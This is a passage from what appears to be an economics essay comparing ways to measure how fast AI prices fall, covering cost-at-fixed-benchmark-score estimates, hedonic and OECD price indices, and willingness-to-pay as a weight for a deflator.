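Other researchers fix a level of performance and ask what it costs to reach it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. They then fitted

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t + error

where t is time in years and β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. For the models that remain, costs fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and October 2025. When they included every model, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two.

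*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) extends this approach to five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and estimates that prices have fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. In January 2025, o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for about 0.04 cents, a fall of roughly 725-fold according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026).

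| Measure | Period | Price it follows | Fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched models (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | The same model's tokens | 7% |
| Hedonic index (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens at constant capability, all models | 40% (29% to 59% across methods) |
| OECD index | March 2023 to January 2025 | AI models of several kinds, adjusted for quality | 58% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to October 2025 | A benchmark run at a constant score, best-value models | 80% to 90% |
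| Roodman | Since 2023 | The cheapest way to reach a score | 92% |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, built its index from models' characteristics, prices and providers. Zhu reports a total fall of about 80 percent, which gives the yearly figure. The OECD index covers an earlier period and more kinds of AI than Zhu's index, so the similarity to his fastest estimate may be a coincidence.

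The last two rows measure how quickly costs fall for a buyer who looks for the lowest price. In a similar calculation with Zhu's own data, the lowest token price fell by 37 percent a year among models more capable than the January 2025 median, and by 57 percent among those above the top-quartile threshold. These declines are still much slower than those in the last two rows, perhaps partly because newer models also need fewer tokens to reach a given score.

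A fixed score has an advantage over a capability scale because it requires no assumption about distances. It assumes only that two models with the same score are equally good, much as Nordhaus treated a lumen from a candle and a lumen from a bulb as the same. But a score is a less reliable unit than a lumen. GPQA Diamond is among the six benchmarks Zhu flagged. If a small model scored 75 percent partly because its developer trained it on similar questions, it would be a worse model than o3, and some of the 725-fold fall in price would reflect lower quality.

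Roodman's method also works better for models whose scores depend on how much the user spends. Letting an AI agent work longer often raises its score, so a single capability number requires choosing a budget. *metrics of model ability* (2026) says that evaluators commonly spend until the score levels off, but that fixing the budget is less useful for agents that keep improving at high levels of spending. Roodman's method can compare every setting of a model and use the cheapest one that reaches the target.

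A deflator, however, has to combine price declines at different performance levels, which vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving GPQA scores in the lowest range fell 1.7-fold a year, while the cost for the highest range fell 31-fold. The right average depends on how much people spend at each level. Customers also don't stay at one level. The typical cost of running a benchmark stayed the same or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

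The price decline may also be slowing. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper report on Roodman's study, says prices fell 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent a quarter two years later. Sustained for a year, the first rate would cut prices 75-fold and the second less than fivefold. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) applies the 13-fold rate to the past five years, but the measurements begin in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the earlier part is an extrapolation.

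### What buyers would pay

Zhu's price gradient is the nearest AI equivalent of the market rate between bread and haircuts. It values capability by what customers are charged for a better model. But Rosen's objection applies, because the gradient reflects sellers' costs and mark-ups as well as buyers' tastes. Zhu adds that some companies subsidise their prices or set them strategically. The gradient also can't be used to correct errors in the capability scale, because it is measured per unit of that scale.

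Researchers could measure willingness to pay directly, as Brynjolfsson and his colleagues did for Facebook. They could offer a firm a choice between two models for its own work and vary the price difference until the firm was indifferent. Suppose the firm would pay up to $2 more per task for model B than for model A, and up to $5 more for model C than for model B. The improvement from B to C would then be worth two and a half times as much to that firm as the improvement from A to B. This ratio is meaningful because dollars have a true zero, and calculating it doesn't require a benchmark, an assumed curve or an anchor.

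Ordinary purchases already put rough limits on how much a model improvement is worth to customers. If a firm pays $5 per task for a new model when the old one costs $2, the improvement must be worth at least $3 to it, provided it knows how good both models are. A firm that stays with the old model values the improvement at $3 or less. With enough customers facing different prices, an economist could estimate how these values are distributed.

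Buyers' answers would vary far more than the price of a loaf of bread does. A translation agency may pay nothing for better research mathematics, while a chip designer may pay a great deal. Adding up the dollars gives richer buyers more weight, which is the difficulty Samuelson found in comparing national incomes. Some firms might also pay mainly to keep up with rivals who have the same model. Their combined willingness to pay would then overstate their combined gain, as it did for students who used TikTok.

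Willingness to pay seems a good basis for weighting improvements in a deflator, which is meant to measure what customers receive. But it would be a poor substitute for a capability scale. If a new model were much better at breaking into computer networks and no better at office work, law firms would pay nothing extra for it, but a government would still need to know what it can do.
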